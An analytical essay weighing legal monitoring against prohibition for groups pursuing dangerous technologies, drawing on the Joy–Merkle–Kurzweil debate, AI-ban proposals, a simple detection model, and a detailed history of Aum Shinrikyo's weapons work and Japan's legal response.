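# Legal and Watched or Banned and Hidden: How to Treat Groups That Pursue Dangerous Technologies

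## What the choice is, and the arguments on each side

Governments sometimes learn or suspect that a group, a company or another state is working on a technology that could kill a great many people. Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are the established examples, and many researchers now add advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A government can leave the work legal and monitor it, or ban it, knowing that some of those involved may continue in secret. Opponents of bans argue that a banned programme is harder to see than a legal one, and that those who stay in it will be the worst people to have the technology. Supporters of bans reply that legal status helps a dangerous programme more than monitoring hinders it.

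The question is familiar from arms control and policing, and AI has raised it again. By September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States had put forward bills to prohibit superintelligence, as the campaigner Andrea Miotti recounts in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts an agreement that would also restrict some AI research. The evidence on what such bans do comes from a few cases that have little in common, and hardly any of them allow a controlled comparison between a banned actor and a similar one left alone.

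### Five states rather than two

An actor may be legal and observed (observed operation), meaning that its work is lawful and an outside body has both the right and the means to inspect it. The body needs both, because an inspectorate with a right of entry but no trained staff observes very little, as does a well-equipped agency with no right to enter.

An actor may also be legal but unobserved, meaning that no rule forbids its work and nobody monitors it. Many new technologies start this way, since rules tend to come after the work has begun. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) describes "hidden" AI models, which have dangerous capabilities but have not been reported or registered by their developers, or have been overlooked by regulators. Not all of these would break a rule, because many proposed rules apply only above a certain amount of compute, the processing power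 that specialised chips supply for training and running AI systems. As dangerous capabilities come to need less compute, a developer could stay below that threshold and remain legal and unobserved.

If a government bans the work, the actor may stop, because it obeys or because the police close it down. The deterred share is the proportion of actors who give up because of a ban, and much of the argument depends on its size. An actor that disobeys and isn't caught is banned and hidden, and its work is underground activity. The actor may also move abroad, which is a form of displacement, the movement of an activity to another place, platform or country after a restriction. Displacement can look like success to the government that imposed the restriction, but the danger can still reach its country. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* gives the example of a model located outside a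 jurisdiction that people inside it reach through tools that disguise their location.

The usual question is whether to watch an activity or drive it underground, which compares the best case of legality with the worst case of a ban. Supporters of bans can make the opposite mistake by comparing a ban that everyone obeys with a legal activity that nobody inspects. Neither comparison is much use without an estimate of how many actors would obey a ban and how many would be inspected if the activity were legal. An actor can also be watched in one place and hidden in another. A government may open a declared plant to inspectors while it does forbidden work at one it has not reported.

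### Joy, Merkle and Kurzweil

A public exchange in 2000 set out the arguments in a form that writers on AI still use. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, began it in April with *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), which called for "relinquishment" of some lines of research. He worried that genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) differ from the weapons technologies of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to be large. The newer technologies could copy themselves, and Joy expected small groups or even individuals to be able to use them without big facilities. He saw limiting the research as the only option left, because he thought defences would take too long to build and would be about as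 dangerous as the threat.

Joy's model was the United States' unilateral, unconditional decision to give up biological weapons. As he described it, the reasoning was that such weapons take enormous effort to invent but little to copy, so a country that invented them would be arming terrorists and hostile states. He thought verification, meaning outside checks that the parties to a rule are following it, would be difficult but possible. It would need openness from companies, new protection for their trade secrets, and scientists willing to report colleagues despite serious personal consequences. He also saw that verification gets harder the more forbidden work resembles legitimate work, and he expected the resemblance to be close in these fields.

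Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, answered in an interview dated 27 June 2000 in his list of publications. The Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM* preserves the central passage. Merkle said that backing away from a technology would not block it and would only ensure that the most responsible parties did not develop it. Relinquishment, he said, "unless it is absolutely 100 percent effective, is not effective at all". If it were 99.99% effective, he argued, the remaining 0.01% would develop the technology.

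Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied in October with *Promise and Peril* (2000). He accepted most of Joy's account of the danger but thought the remedy was too broad. He argued that nanotechnology was the result of a general trend towards smaller devices, which many separate projects were pursuing for different reasons, and that no one could eliminate it without losing medicines and economic growth. Giving up whole fields, he thought, would push them underground, where "less stable, less responsible practitioners" would have a monopoly on the expertise.

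People who cite Kurzweil against bans often leave out that he supported "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline that nanotechnologists not build things that can reproduce themselves in the natural environment. He also proposed regulatory oversight, technical defences and computer-assisted surveillance by the police, so his position combines a narrow ban with watching. He did not explain why a narrow ban would escape his own objection, since whoever breaks it will also be among the less responsible. His best answer would probably be the point about monopoly. A narrow ban leaves a large lawful community in place, and its members keep the knowledge needed to recognise forbidden work and defend against it.

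The features that made Joy fear these technologies (small groups, ordinary equipment, knowledge that anyone can copy) also make a ban hard to enforce, so the more accurate his description of the danger is, the stronger Kurzweil's objection to his remedy becomes. But Joy's reasoning about biological weapons weakens Merkle's argument. If the first developer does the expensive part and later ones merely copy it, then the 0.01% who ignore a ban may be unable to finish without the work of the 99.99% who respect it.

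A similar dispute broke out among AI safety writers in late 2026. In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026) objected to the view that AI companies worried about safety should each stop on their own, even if they expect the race to continue without them. He still ranked a global pause as the plan with the best chance of survival, so his objection was to voluntary restraint by careful companies, where Merkle's logic is most persuasive. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving answered that a company could pause conditionally, resume if nobody followed, and meanwhile move its staff to safety and product work. A law differs from a voluntary pause because it also binds careless companies within its reach.

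### What lawful status supplies

Kurzweil saw going underground mainly as an escape from constraint, because the work would continue without ethics or regulation. It would also continue without the practical advantages of legal status. A lawful organisation can open a bank account, advertise for chemists, order equipment from an ordinary supplier and complain to a court if officials bother it. If it also does forbidden work, its lawful status gives that work legal cover. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that made nerve gas in the 1990s, had legal cover as a registered religion. A group that loses this cover has to work in secret, which makes it slower and less skilled, raises its expenses and weakens its quality control. It has to recruit people it trusts, who may not know the chemistry.

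Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, reviewed many attempts to restrict technologies. He says in *Differential Technology Development* that bans affect research and commerce more than they affect the technologies themselves. Most researchers work openly, in organisations that try to follow the law, and depend on the rest of society for grants and prestige. Companies avoid fields where they expect lawsuits. Criminals are already breaking the law, so another ban changes little for them. A ban should therefore deter a large share of scientists and firms, but a small share of people who were already outside the law.

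Cutting off money can limit an activity without banning it. A 2006 American law stopped banks and credit card companies from processing payments to online gambling sites, but did not outlaw online gambling itself. Sandberg credits the law with preventing the growth of a market aimed at Americans, although some people still got round it. Restrictions on money can also fail when other funders step in. After Congress barred federal funding in 1996 for research that destroys human embryos, private donors kept paying for stem-cell work, and some US states put up their own funds so that laboratories would not move overseas.

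The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) considered whether stricter rules on which AI research journals and conferences should publish would drive work underground, a milder case than a ban. It accepted that rejected work might circulate on a "black market", out of reach of criticism and scrutiny, but judged this risk very unlikely to be large enough to justify forgoing stricter rules. It reasoned that researchers would mostly adapt because they need reputable publications to advance their careers. The institute had no measurements to support this judgement, and its reasoning hardly applies to people who do not want academic careers.

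The history of recreational drugs supports the other side. Production and use remain widespread after decades of prohibition. According to Sandberg, the laws drastically reduced scientific research on the drugs, while traffickers kept innovating in smuggling and chemistry. This is close to the outcome Kurzweil feared, in which responsible people stop working on a technology and others continue. However, drugs have millions of willing buyers, so traffickers can pay the cost of secrecy out of sales. A prohibited weapon has few buyers, and a small group building one for its own use has no sales to cover that cost.

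### What imperfect bans have achieved

Merkle's premise that an imperfect ban has no effect can be tested against history. Sandberg found no perfect ban, but several imperfect ones appear to have had an effect. For instance, states have acquired and used chemical weapons despite the treaties against them, but he judges that the weapons would be far more common without those treaties.

The best counts are for nuclear weapons. According to Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, some thirty-one countries have at least explored a weapons programme, seventeen launched one and ten acquired deliverable weapons. Nine have them today. Knox and Squassoni (2021) note that several others gave up covert programmes, and that South Africa dismantled the half-dozen weapons it had built. They report that most observers think the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty was pivotal in halting the spread.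 This is an informed opinion about what would have happened without the treaty, and the treaty's effect is hard to isolate because states with little interest in the bomb had little reason not to join. Sandberg thinks political pressure has mattered more than the law.

States that tried to build the bomb in secret provide more direct evidence about hiding. A review by NDU Press (2024) of the political scientist Vipin Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb* reports that ten states tried and only South Africa succeeded. In MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, Narang attributes that success partly to geography, because the United States suspected a programme but had poor coverage of the southern hemisphere and little concrete information. One success in ten is far fewer than Merkle's argument suggests, since he describes whoever ignores the ban as going on to develop the technology. But the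 figure is limited evidence about banned groups. Narang's category covers states that hid, whether or not they had accepted a legal prohibition, and all of them needed scarce material and large plants. A group working with cheap equipment would leave fewer traces.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes the stronger claim that early rules on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology constrained bad actors and benefited the countries that complied. The nuclear counts partly support this. Biology is a poor example, because the treaty against biological weapons has no enforcement body, as Sandberg points out, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after signing it. Joy's proposal has the same weakness, since he called for verification similar to that for biological weapons, on a much larger scale.

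According to Sandberg, bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single body can decide on a ban and enforce it. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. American export controls on encryption in the 1990s largely failed because computer code is so easy to move. Some apparent successes are weak evidence that bans work. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning and nobody has built an industry on it, but Sandberg attributes this to a lack of demand, so the bans may have had little effect.

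Sandberg's list does not support the claim that only a perfect ban has any effect. But he expects somebody to develop cheap and deadly technologies sooner or later, whatever the law. A ban would only delay them, and the value of the delay depends on what other people do in the meantime.

### An illustrative model

A small calculation with invented numbers helps to show where the two sides disagree. Suppose an actor needs T years to finish its work, and each year the authorities have a probability d of finding and stopping it. If each year's outcome is independent of the others, the actor escapes for all T years, and so succeeds, with probability (1 − d)^T.

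| Invented case | Years needed | Yearly chance of being found and stopped | Chance of success | Deterred share needed to beat "legal, well watched" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, well watched | 5 | 20% | 33% | – |
| Legal, poorly watched | 5 | 5% | 77% | – |
| Banned, hidden and slowed | 10 | 10% | 35% | about 6% |
| Banned, hidden, not slowed | 5 | 10% | 59% | about 45% |

The last column comes from comparing average chances of success. If a ban makes a share s of actors give up, the average chance under the ban is (1 − s) times a hidden actor's chance. The ban does better when this average is lower than a legal actor's chance. If hiding halves the yearly risk of being stopped but doubles the time the work takes, the two effects nearly cancel, and the ban does better if it deters more than about one actor in seventeen. If hiding adds no time, the ban has to deter nearly half. With these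 detection rates, a ban that deterred nobody would do as well as legality if secrecy stretched five years of work to about ten and a half.

The comparison depends even more on how well the legal actor is watched. If its watchers have only a 5% chance of stopping it each year, the ban does better in both hidden cases, even if it deters nobody. The case for leaving an activity legal therefore depends on inspecting it well, and inspection costs money and needs legal powers that a government may not have.

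The same arithmetic applies to Merkle's claim if a single success anywhere would be a catastrophe. Suppose ten actors are legal and well watched, and each one's success is independent of the others'. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%. A ban that deters nine of them and slows the tenth lowers that chance to 35%. If there are a hundred actors and the ban deters the same share, ten remain, and the chance is about 99%. So Merkle is nearly right if many capable actors would persist despite a ban, but wrong if few would. His own figure of 99.99% would leave one actor in ten thousand, which by this arithmetic would be a very large improvement.

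The model holds d constant, although an authority may improve with practice and a hidden actor may grow careless or more skilled. It ignores displacement, the lawful benefits that a ban destroys, and harm from accidents along the way. It also ignores the value of delay, so a weapon finished in year ten counts the same as one finished in year five. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models secret nuclear work in more detail. It multiplies the rate at which states attempt a secret breakout by the chance that an attempt escapes detection, and adds up the results over a planning horizon. The chance of detection can rise or fall over time with an index of technological advantage. The paper calls the total a probability, but it is an expected number of undetected attempts and can exceed one. The paper calibrates the model to international nuclear inspectors' goal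 of detecting 90% of significant diversions of material, which may not carry over to plants they don't know about.

A more serious omission is that the actors who persist may be more dangerous than the ones who give up. Suppose a persistent actor's success would do ten times as much harm as that of an actor the ban would deter. The share of actors that the ban must deter then rises from about 6% to about 39% in the slowed case, and from about 45% to about 89% in the other. These higher thresholds weaken the case for bans, but they assume that inspectors would see the worst actors' work clearly if it were legal. A group that intends mass murder has reasons to conceal its real work under either regime, so leaving the activity legal may only give it access to banking and suppliers while it hides.

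The single number d also combines the chance of finding an activity with the chance of stopping it. Suppose watchers notice dangerous work at a legal laboratory in half of all years, and officials act on one warning in ten. The laboratory then has a 5% chance of being stopped each year, and it succeeds 77% of the time despite being watched. A ban can help here even if it makes the work harder to see, because officials can shut down banned work simply because it is banned, but must show that something has gone wrong before they can shut down legal work. This advantage is smaller between states, because a government that catches another breaking a treaty can't send police and may have to choose between sanctions, force and doing nothing.

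## Aum Shinrikyo to 1995: a registered religion that made nerve gas

Aum Shinrikyo was a legal organisation throughout the years when its leaders tried to make biological and chemical weapons. The Tokyo metropolitan government registered it as a religious corporation in August 1989. Its members first attempted a mass poisoning the following spring, and on 20 March 1995 they released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway. Supporters of bans can cite what Aum did with its legal status, and opponents of bans can reply that hardly anyone was watching it.

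Most of the detail about the weapons work comes from a project that Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews with former leaders, some of them under sentence of death. The second edition, also published in Japanese as *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), adds interviews and corrects the account of the nerve-gas plant. It lists twenty-five interviews with six people. Twenty of these were with Masami Tsuchiya, the group's best chemist, or Tomomasa Nakagawa, its leader's doctor. Prison rules limited interviews to an hour and forbade recording, and the head of the biological programme refused to talk. Those who did talk were recalling events up to two decades old and had some reason to say that they had only followed orders.

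### Registration and the first killings

Chizuo Matsumoto, a partially blind acupuncturist who later took the name Shoko Asahara, opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984. He came to preach that the world was heading for destruction and that his followers would survive it. By the end of 1989, according to Danzig and colleagues, the group had about 4,000 members, including some 390 monks and nuns, who had given it everything they owned and cut ties with their families. Many recruits were minors, and their parents complained.

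Aum's wish for legal status contributed to its first crime. In September 1988, while the group was seeking registration as a religion, a follower accidentally drowned during training. Asahara told his lieutenants that publicity would make them lose momentum, and they burned the body in secret. When a friend of the dead man decided to leave a few months later, Asahara had him killed for fear that he would go to the police. Aum had therefore already committed a murder when it applied for registration in April 1989.

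An applicant for registration had to show that it had existed for three years, owned premises, and let people join and leave freely. Aum had violated the last condition by murdering a member who wanted to leave, but officials did not know this. They initially refused the application because of the parents' protests. Aum's members then confronted officials, sent letters, held demonstrations and threatened to sue the governor. Under this pressure, the metropolitan government approved the application in August. Registration brought tax advantages and legal protection against state interference.

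That October a weekly magazine began a series on Aum's treatment of its members, and the families who responded formed an association. Their lawyer, Tsutsumi Sakamoto, found evidence of fraud. Aum had, for instance, charged followers thousands of dollars to drink Asahara's blood, citing a university test that had never taken place. Sakamoto told Aum's representatives on 31 October that he would make his findings public. In the early hours of 4 November members broke into his home and killed him, his wife and their one-year-old son. They left an Aum badge behind and took nothing of value. When the police went to question Aum sixteen days later, Asahara and several of the killers had already left for the group's office in Bonn.

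### Weapons work behind the religion

Aum also put up 25 candidates in the parliamentary election of February 1990, spent about $7 million and won no seats. Asahara had predicted victory, but had privately reasoned that defeat would be a divine sign to go ahead with his plans for destruction. Between March and July 1990 the group released large quantities of what its leaders hoped was botulinum toxin, an extremely strong poison that certain bacteria produce. It harmed nobody, and no official noticed. In 1993 the group tried anthrax, but the bacteria it spread belonged to a harmless strain that vets use to vaccinate livestock.

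The lawful side of the organisation supplied land, money and equipment. In May 1990 an Aum leader used a front company to buy land in the village of Namino, where the group soon began installing equipment for chemical weapons. Other front companies later bought chemicals in bulk. Tsuchiya told the researchers that he ordered his first apparatus openly, through Aum's known affiliates, because his superiors had said the sarin was for testing the group's defences and he didn't think the project was illegal. The group built a chemical plant near Mount Fuji, and about a hundred followers worked there. The United Nations later estimated that the plant cost $30 million.

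The plant never produced finished sarin. Danzig and colleagues first believed it had made a little, but concluded in their second edition that all of Aum's sarin came from laboratories. Nakagawa blamed the failure on leaders who could not manage a large engineering project. He thought Aum would have reached mass production within a few more years, so how quickly the authorities acted mattered a great deal.

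### Matsumoto and the warnings

On 27 June 1994, members of Aum released sarin beside the lodgings of three judges in Matsumoto, a city in central Japan. The judges were due to rule in a fraud case that local landowners had brought against the group. Seven people died according to counts at the time, or eight according to Danzig and colleagues, and hundreds more were injured. All three judges fell ill, and the court postponed its ruling.

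*Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), which staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations compiled after visiting Tokyo, gives a long chronology of Aum's crimes. It notes that most of these came to light only after the subway attack, so the chronology exaggerates what an alert official could have known. Takashi Kakimi, who oversaw the investigation as head of the National Police Agency's criminal affairs bureau, describes what the police did know in *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* (2025), summarised in a review on nippon.com. Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the Danzig project, adds a detail about the anthrax attempt in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The following account of the warnings that reached the authorities before March 1995 draws on these sources.

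| When | What the authorities learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Families complained that Aum was kidnapping and assaulting recruits and relatives | Tokyo refused registration, then granted it |
| November 1989 | Sakamoto vanished with his family, and an Aum badge lay in his home | Police questioned Aum late and hardly investigated it |
| October 1990 | Aum had bought the Namino land by deception | Police arrested three leaders but did not learn of the weapons work |
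| June 1993 | About 100 people in Koto ward, Tokyo, complained of fumes from a building with links to Aum | Police took samples but left them untested until after the subway attack |
| September 1993 | Australian officials found dangerous chemicals in the luggage of Asahara's party | Australia prosecuted two members and later refused the group visas |
| July 1994 | Neighbours reported a strong smell near the site at Mount Fuji | Police went there, Aum refused them entry, and they left it at that |
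| August 1994 | One of the Matsumoto victims was a judge in a case against Aum, an Aum affiliate had bought chemicals suitable for sarin, and an Aum newsletter had mentioned sarin before the attack | The National Police Agency recognised that Aum was dangerous |
| September 1994 | The agency heard that fumes had killed plants near the Mount Fuji site | It ordered soil samples on 7 October |
| 16 November 1994 | The agency's laboratory found sarin residue in the soil | Police did not search the site for another eighteen weeks |

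Each of the early warnings could be explained without weapons. The bad smell might have been an ordinary nuisance, and quarrels over land do not usually point to plans for mass murder. By August 1994 such explanations were much harder to believe, because the police knew of a sarin attack, a victim who had been about to rule on Aum's case, and a record of chemical purchases. The soil result then linked the group's premises to the gas. The public learned of the link on 1 January 1995, when Japanese newspapers reported that sarin compounds had been found near the site. That month Kyle Olson, an expert outside government, predicted that the people behind the Matsumoto attack would strike the Tokyo subway next, although he did not name Aum.

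### Why the police did not act sooner

In the early years, the police seem to have left Aum alone mainly out of deference to religion. Danzig and colleagues write that Japan in the 1990s gave religious organisations wide freedom, worried little about terrorism and had a fragmented police. Japanese specialists told the Senate subcommittee's staff that Aum regularly seized former members and opponents in the street without any interference from the police. The Sakamoto case supports their account, though most of them were speaking after the disaster, when blaming the police was easy. The police knew that the family was missing and had an obvious enemy, and they had a badge as evidence. According to nippon.com's reviewer, who covered the attacks as a reporter, they also had a tip-off from an Aum follower. The reviewer thinks a determined inquiry into the disappearance might have stopped the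 later killings.

After the Matsumoto attack, police in Nagano prefecture focused on a local man, a former chemical salesman who kept chemicals at home. Investigators supposed that he had released the gas by accident while mixing weedkiller. The subcommittee's staff note that nothing in his house could have had such effects. Suspicion of him slowed the search for other explanations, though by early August Nagano's police chief was sending reports that pointed towards Aum.

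Japan's police forces also had separate territories. Only those of Nagano, Yamanashi and Kanagawa had jurisdiction over cases involving Aum. The national agency wanted to use the larger and more skilled Tokyo force but, according to Kakimi, could not because there had been no Aum case in the capital. There was no case only because nobody had followed up the fumes of June 1993, which came from an attempt to spread anthrax in Tokyo. Testing the samples might have given the Tokyo force a case more than a year before the subway attack, although a harmless strain of the bacterium might not have alarmed anyone. The force got a case in February 1995, when Aum members abducted Kiyoshi Kariya, an employee of a Tokyo notary's office, who died in captivity. The police then set a raid for 22 March and named this crime on the search warrant.

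Senior officials were also afraid of sending their men into a nerve-gas plant. They needed protective clothing from the Defence Agency and had to consult prosecutors. These precautions were sensible, but by the end of the year the police had still not set a date for the raid. Kakimi was partly explaining his own decisions, so he had an interest in stressing constraints. Even so, his reviewer thought the police had been too cautious and should have raided the plant in November, when they understood the danger.

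The law was another obstacle. No Japanese statute forbade making poison gas, as Danzig and colleagues point out, so evidence of sarin did not by itself allow a prosecution. The police had to tie members of Aum to a particular murder, assault or kidnapping, which they eventually did with a fingerprint.

### Legal but unobserved

Aum was legal, but it was not a case of observed operation, because no outside body was inspecting it. Its history is therefore no evidence about how such a group behaves when competent inspectors visit, although it is sometimes cited as proof that leaving a dangerous group legal in order to watch it does not work. Officials in Tokyo considered Aum's application in 1989. After that, neither the Senate staff nor Danzig's team records any official entering an Aum laboratory until March 1995. The detection lag, meaning the time between the start of a dangerous activity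 and the responsible authority learning of it, was more than four years, counting from the first release in 1990 to the police's conclusions of August 1994.

The Aum case is better evidence about the value of banning a particular kind of work. If making nerve gas had been a crime, the laboratory result of 16 November would have been grounds for a search, whatever the police could prove about Matsumoto. Parliament could have passed such a law without touching Aum's status as a religion. This approach resembles the combination of narrow prohibitions and surveillance that Kurzweil recommended. Such a law would not have removed the other causes of delay, since the police would still have needed protective clothing and enough investigators.

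It is difficult to say how much registration in particular helped Aum. The tax advantages helped the group, whose assets the Senate subcommittee's staff put at $1 billion in an early estimate. But Aum bought its land and chemicals through front companies, which it could have set up even if Tokyo had refused to register it. Officials were probably reluctant to intrude as much because Aum was a religion as because it was registered. Refusing registration would therefore have removed only part of its legal protection.

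An outright ban would have gone further, because Aum could not then have recruited openly, held property in its own name or run a plant with a hundred workers. Many of those workers did not know what they were helping to make, and most would probably have left a banned organisation. According to Bleek, however, about a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the crimes themselves, and they persisted through years of failure. A few of them made all the sarin that Aum ever used. A ban might therefore have deterred nearly all the members but left the inner circle in place, though with much less money and nowhere convenient to work.

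### What a little enforcement and a lot of secrecy did

Danzig and colleagues called the police pursuit of Aum "remarkably lax", but found that enforcement badly disrupted the weapons programmes, even when it was occasional or Aum merely expected it. The arrests of October 1990 are the clearest example. The police were investigating a land purchase and knew nothing about weapons, but Aum's leaders assumed that a search was coming, dismantled the equipment at Namino and destroyed the traces of their biological and chemical work. The three arrested men spent about fifty days in custody, and quarrels with the village and the courts took up much of the other leaders' time. The biological programme did not resume until 1992, though the arrests may not account for the whole gap, because the programmes also depended on Asahara's moods.

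Similar things happened later. When the smell in Koto ward brought the police to the door in 1993, Aum stopped spraying there and moved the work to its site near Mount Fuji. This displacement within Japan delayed the work but did not end it. After the accident of July 1994, Aum apparently took apart the vehicle it had used at Matsumoto because it feared the police would find it. The Senate subcommittee's staff relayed a suggestion that this left the group with no tested means of releasing the gas when it decided to attack Tokyo.

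Danzig and colleagues found that fear of punishment affected what Aum's leaders did from month to month, but found no sign that it affected their commitment to the weapons. Bleek thinks the lack of consequences for early crimes emboldened them, and he recommends responding firmly to a group's first, smaller offences. Both may be right. Aum's leaders had got away with at least four murders by the end of 1989, so their indifference to the police is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to a police force that caught offenders.

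Secrecy also hampered Aum's weapons work, even though the organisation was legal. The leaders told only a small circle the real purpose of the work. They could not advertise for specialists, as a company or a government would, so they gave each task to the trusted member whose skills seemed closest. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had trained on viruses, but the programme used bacteria. He was also senior enough to keep his position despite his failures, and the others had few ways to check whether the fault lay in the bacteria or in the equipment. Aum feared being traced, so it did not order bacteria from established collections. It also built much of its own machinery, which often broke. These losses of skill, speed and quality are a secrecy cost, meaning what an actor loses by hiding its work.

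Secrecy hurt the chemical programme less. Its ingredients had ordinary commercial uses, so front companies could buy them without attracting much notice, and Tsuchiya could learn most of what he needed from published literature. Biology depended more on practice. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as saying at the study's launch that growing bacteria in a laboratory takes "a hands-on feel". Legal cover therefore helped the chemical programme get bulk supplies but did little for the biological programme, which needed expert colleagues. Secrecy was one reason for failure, but Asahara also demanded quick results, and rank often counted for more than competence. In 1994 Tsuchiya had to use a production method he considered inferior because the people who preferred it outranked him.

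### An attack in expectation of a raid

The police raid that should have ended Aum's weapons work helped to bring on the subway attack. Aum's leaders learned that the police were coming, and on 18 March they planned to release sarin on trains that passed close to police headquarters. Kakimi reveals that six Tokyo police officers were Aum followers, so one of them may have tipped off the leaders. According to the Senate subcommittee's staff, the police had evidence that the leaders hoped to disrupt the investigation and gain time to flee or destroy evidence. Danzig and colleagues think that Asahara also wanted to fulfil his own prophecies of catastrophe. The attack killed 13 people by their count and 14 by later counts. It harmed more than 6,000, probably hundreds of them seriously. The raid still went ahead on 22 March.

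Aum's earlier conduct makes it hard to accept that the police should have left the group alone. Aum had been trying to poison large numbers of people since 1990, and it had killed with sarin at Matsumoto when no raid was in prospect. On 15 March, three days before the leaders planned the subway attack, members released what they believed to be botulinum toxin at Kasumigaseki, the station at the centre of that attack. They may already have feared a raid by then, but that fear does not explain the earlier attacks. The expected raid probably determined when Aum attacked and how well it had prepared, and had less to do with whether it would attack at all.

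Fear of the police also made the attack less deadly. After the newspaper report of 1 January, Aum's leaders ordered Nakagawa and others to destroy the group's stocks of nerve agents, and the disposal and concealment lasted until the end of February. In March the chemists hurriedly made a new batch from an ingredient that Nakagawa had hidden. The new batch was about half as pure as the gas used at Matsumoto. Danzig and colleagues believe that the death toll would have been higher if Aum had kept its purer stock or had found a better way to release what it had. Within three months, the expectation of a raid led Aum first to destroy its weapons and then to use what it could still make.

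This complicates the argument that the police should have raided Aum as soon as they had the soil result. In November 1994 Aum still had its purer sarin. A surprise raid could have seized it, but a raid that leaked might have led to a worse attack than the one in March. The police had good reason to prepare carefully, but they took eighteen weeks. In that time the press published the evidence, Aum used another nerve agent, VX, to kill a man it suspected of informing on it, and the group had time to learn of the police's plans. The danger lies in the time between a group realising it is about to be searched and the police arriving. Regular unannounced inspections would keep that time short, and might also make followers less likely to mistake a visit for the final assault that Asahara had taught them to expect.

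Even a successful raid left some danger behind. By early September the police had carried out more than 500 raids and arrested 398 followers. Meanwhile, members who were still free placed cyanide devices in railway stations and sent the governor of Tokyo a letter bomb that maimed his secretary. A formal ban would have given the group more warning than a raid, because a government normally has to announce a ban and defend it in court. When a group already has a weapon, it is safer to seize the weapon and arrest the leaders before seeking a ban. Japan began with raids and arrests, and a court dissolved the religious corporation later in 1995.

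## Aum's successors since 1995: surveillance instead of a ban

Japan never banned Aum Shinrikyo. A court took away its registration as a religion in 1995, a government commission refused in 1997 to outlaw it, and parliament passed a law in 1999 that lets officials inspect it. Its successor groups, which have about 1,600 members in Japan, have been subject to that law since January 2000. They are much closer to operating under observation than Aum was before the subway attack, because an outside body now has the right and the staff to enter their premises.

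### What dissolution took away

The prosecutor asked the Tokyo District Court to dissolve Aum as a religious corporation on 30 June 1995. The court agreed on 30 October after four months of closed sessions, and the High Court upheld the order on 19 December, according to Mullins's 1997 review article, *The Political and Legal Response to Aum-Related Violence in Japan*. *The Dissolution of Aum Shinri Kyô as a Religious Corporation* (Madden, 1997) translates the rulings. The District Court reasoned that Aum had abandoned its purpose as a religion when it set up a plant to make sarin, and the Supreme Court later held that the order did not violate the followers' religious freedom. The District Court threw away its file on the case in 2006, so historians can't consult it (時事通信, *オウム解散命令の記録廃棄 「永久保存」対象外、06年に*, 2022).

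The order ended Aum's tax advantages as a religious corporation, but members could still worship together and run businesses, so it did less than many people supposed. Bankruptcy hurt them more. Donations had fallen, victims were claiming compensation, and in December the court froze Aum's assets and appointed someone to sell them.

On 8 December, Parliament also tightened the law on religious corporations. Any corporation active in more than one prefecture now came under the Education Ministry, had to send it accounts and lists of officers and property every year, and could face questions from officials. Most religious bodies had objected to the bill. The president of Soka Gakkai, the country's largest new religion, had accused the governing party of using Aum as a pretext to curb his organisation's political influence. The new duties never applied to Aum, because it stopped being a religious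 corporation on 19 December. Dissolution left Aum legal but removed it from the only system that would have required it to report regularly to the state, so apart from the criminal investigations it was again unobserved.

### The ban that Japan rejected

Some officials wanted to go further and use the Anti-Subversive Activities Law, a 1952 law aimed mainly at communists. Invoking it would have barred Aum's members from recruiting, raising money, training under their leaders and publishing the group's teachings. The Public Security Intelligence Agency (公安調査庁), part of the Justice Ministry, held its first hearing in January 1996. On 11 July it asked the Public Security Examination Commission, a separate body that decides such cases, to invoke the law. The Commission unanimously refused on 31 January 1997 because it saw too little evidence of future danger. Mullins's article dates the refusal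 to 1996, which must be a mistake, since the agency had not yet made its request in January of that year.

To succeed, the agency had to show that Aum's violence was political and likely to recur. Mullins reports that Torii, a legal writer, thought it could show neither. In Torii's view, Aum had killed to protect its registration, not to overthrow the state, and its leaders were now in custody. Masaki Kitō, a lawyer who favoured tighter control of religions, still advised waiting for the results of the trials and the dissolution. He pointed out that restrictions on an organisation could last only six months, and that the police had no precedent for monitoring one under this law. The Japan Federation of Bar Associations had long considered the law unconstitutional. The harshest critics suspected that the agency was looking for work. It was founded in 1952 to watch groups such as the Communist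 Party, its staff had fallen from 2,000 to 1,750, and further cuts seemed likely.

Mullins doesn't describe anyone objecting that a ban would drive members underground. The people who worried about hidden activity wanted stronger measures, because they thought loyal members might have stocks of weapons and chemicals. One review article can't cover everything people said at the time, but it suggests that the ban failed mainly on constitutional grounds and because Aum looked finished, and that few people, if any, had worked out whether a legal group would be easier to watch.

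### How the 1999 law works

The 1999 law covers organisations whose members have committed or attempted indiscriminate mass murder as part of the organisation's activities. *公安調査庁、オウム真理教の観察処分の更新を請求* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the procedure. At the agency's request, the Commission can place a group under observation for up to three years if it meets one of several conditions, such as still being influenced by the person behind the killings or keeping a doctrine that encourages murder. The group must then report its officers, members and assets within thirty days, and every three months after that. Investigators may enter its premises and examine what they find there. Anyone who refuses, obstructs or evades an inspection risks up to a year in prison or a fine of 500,000 yen.

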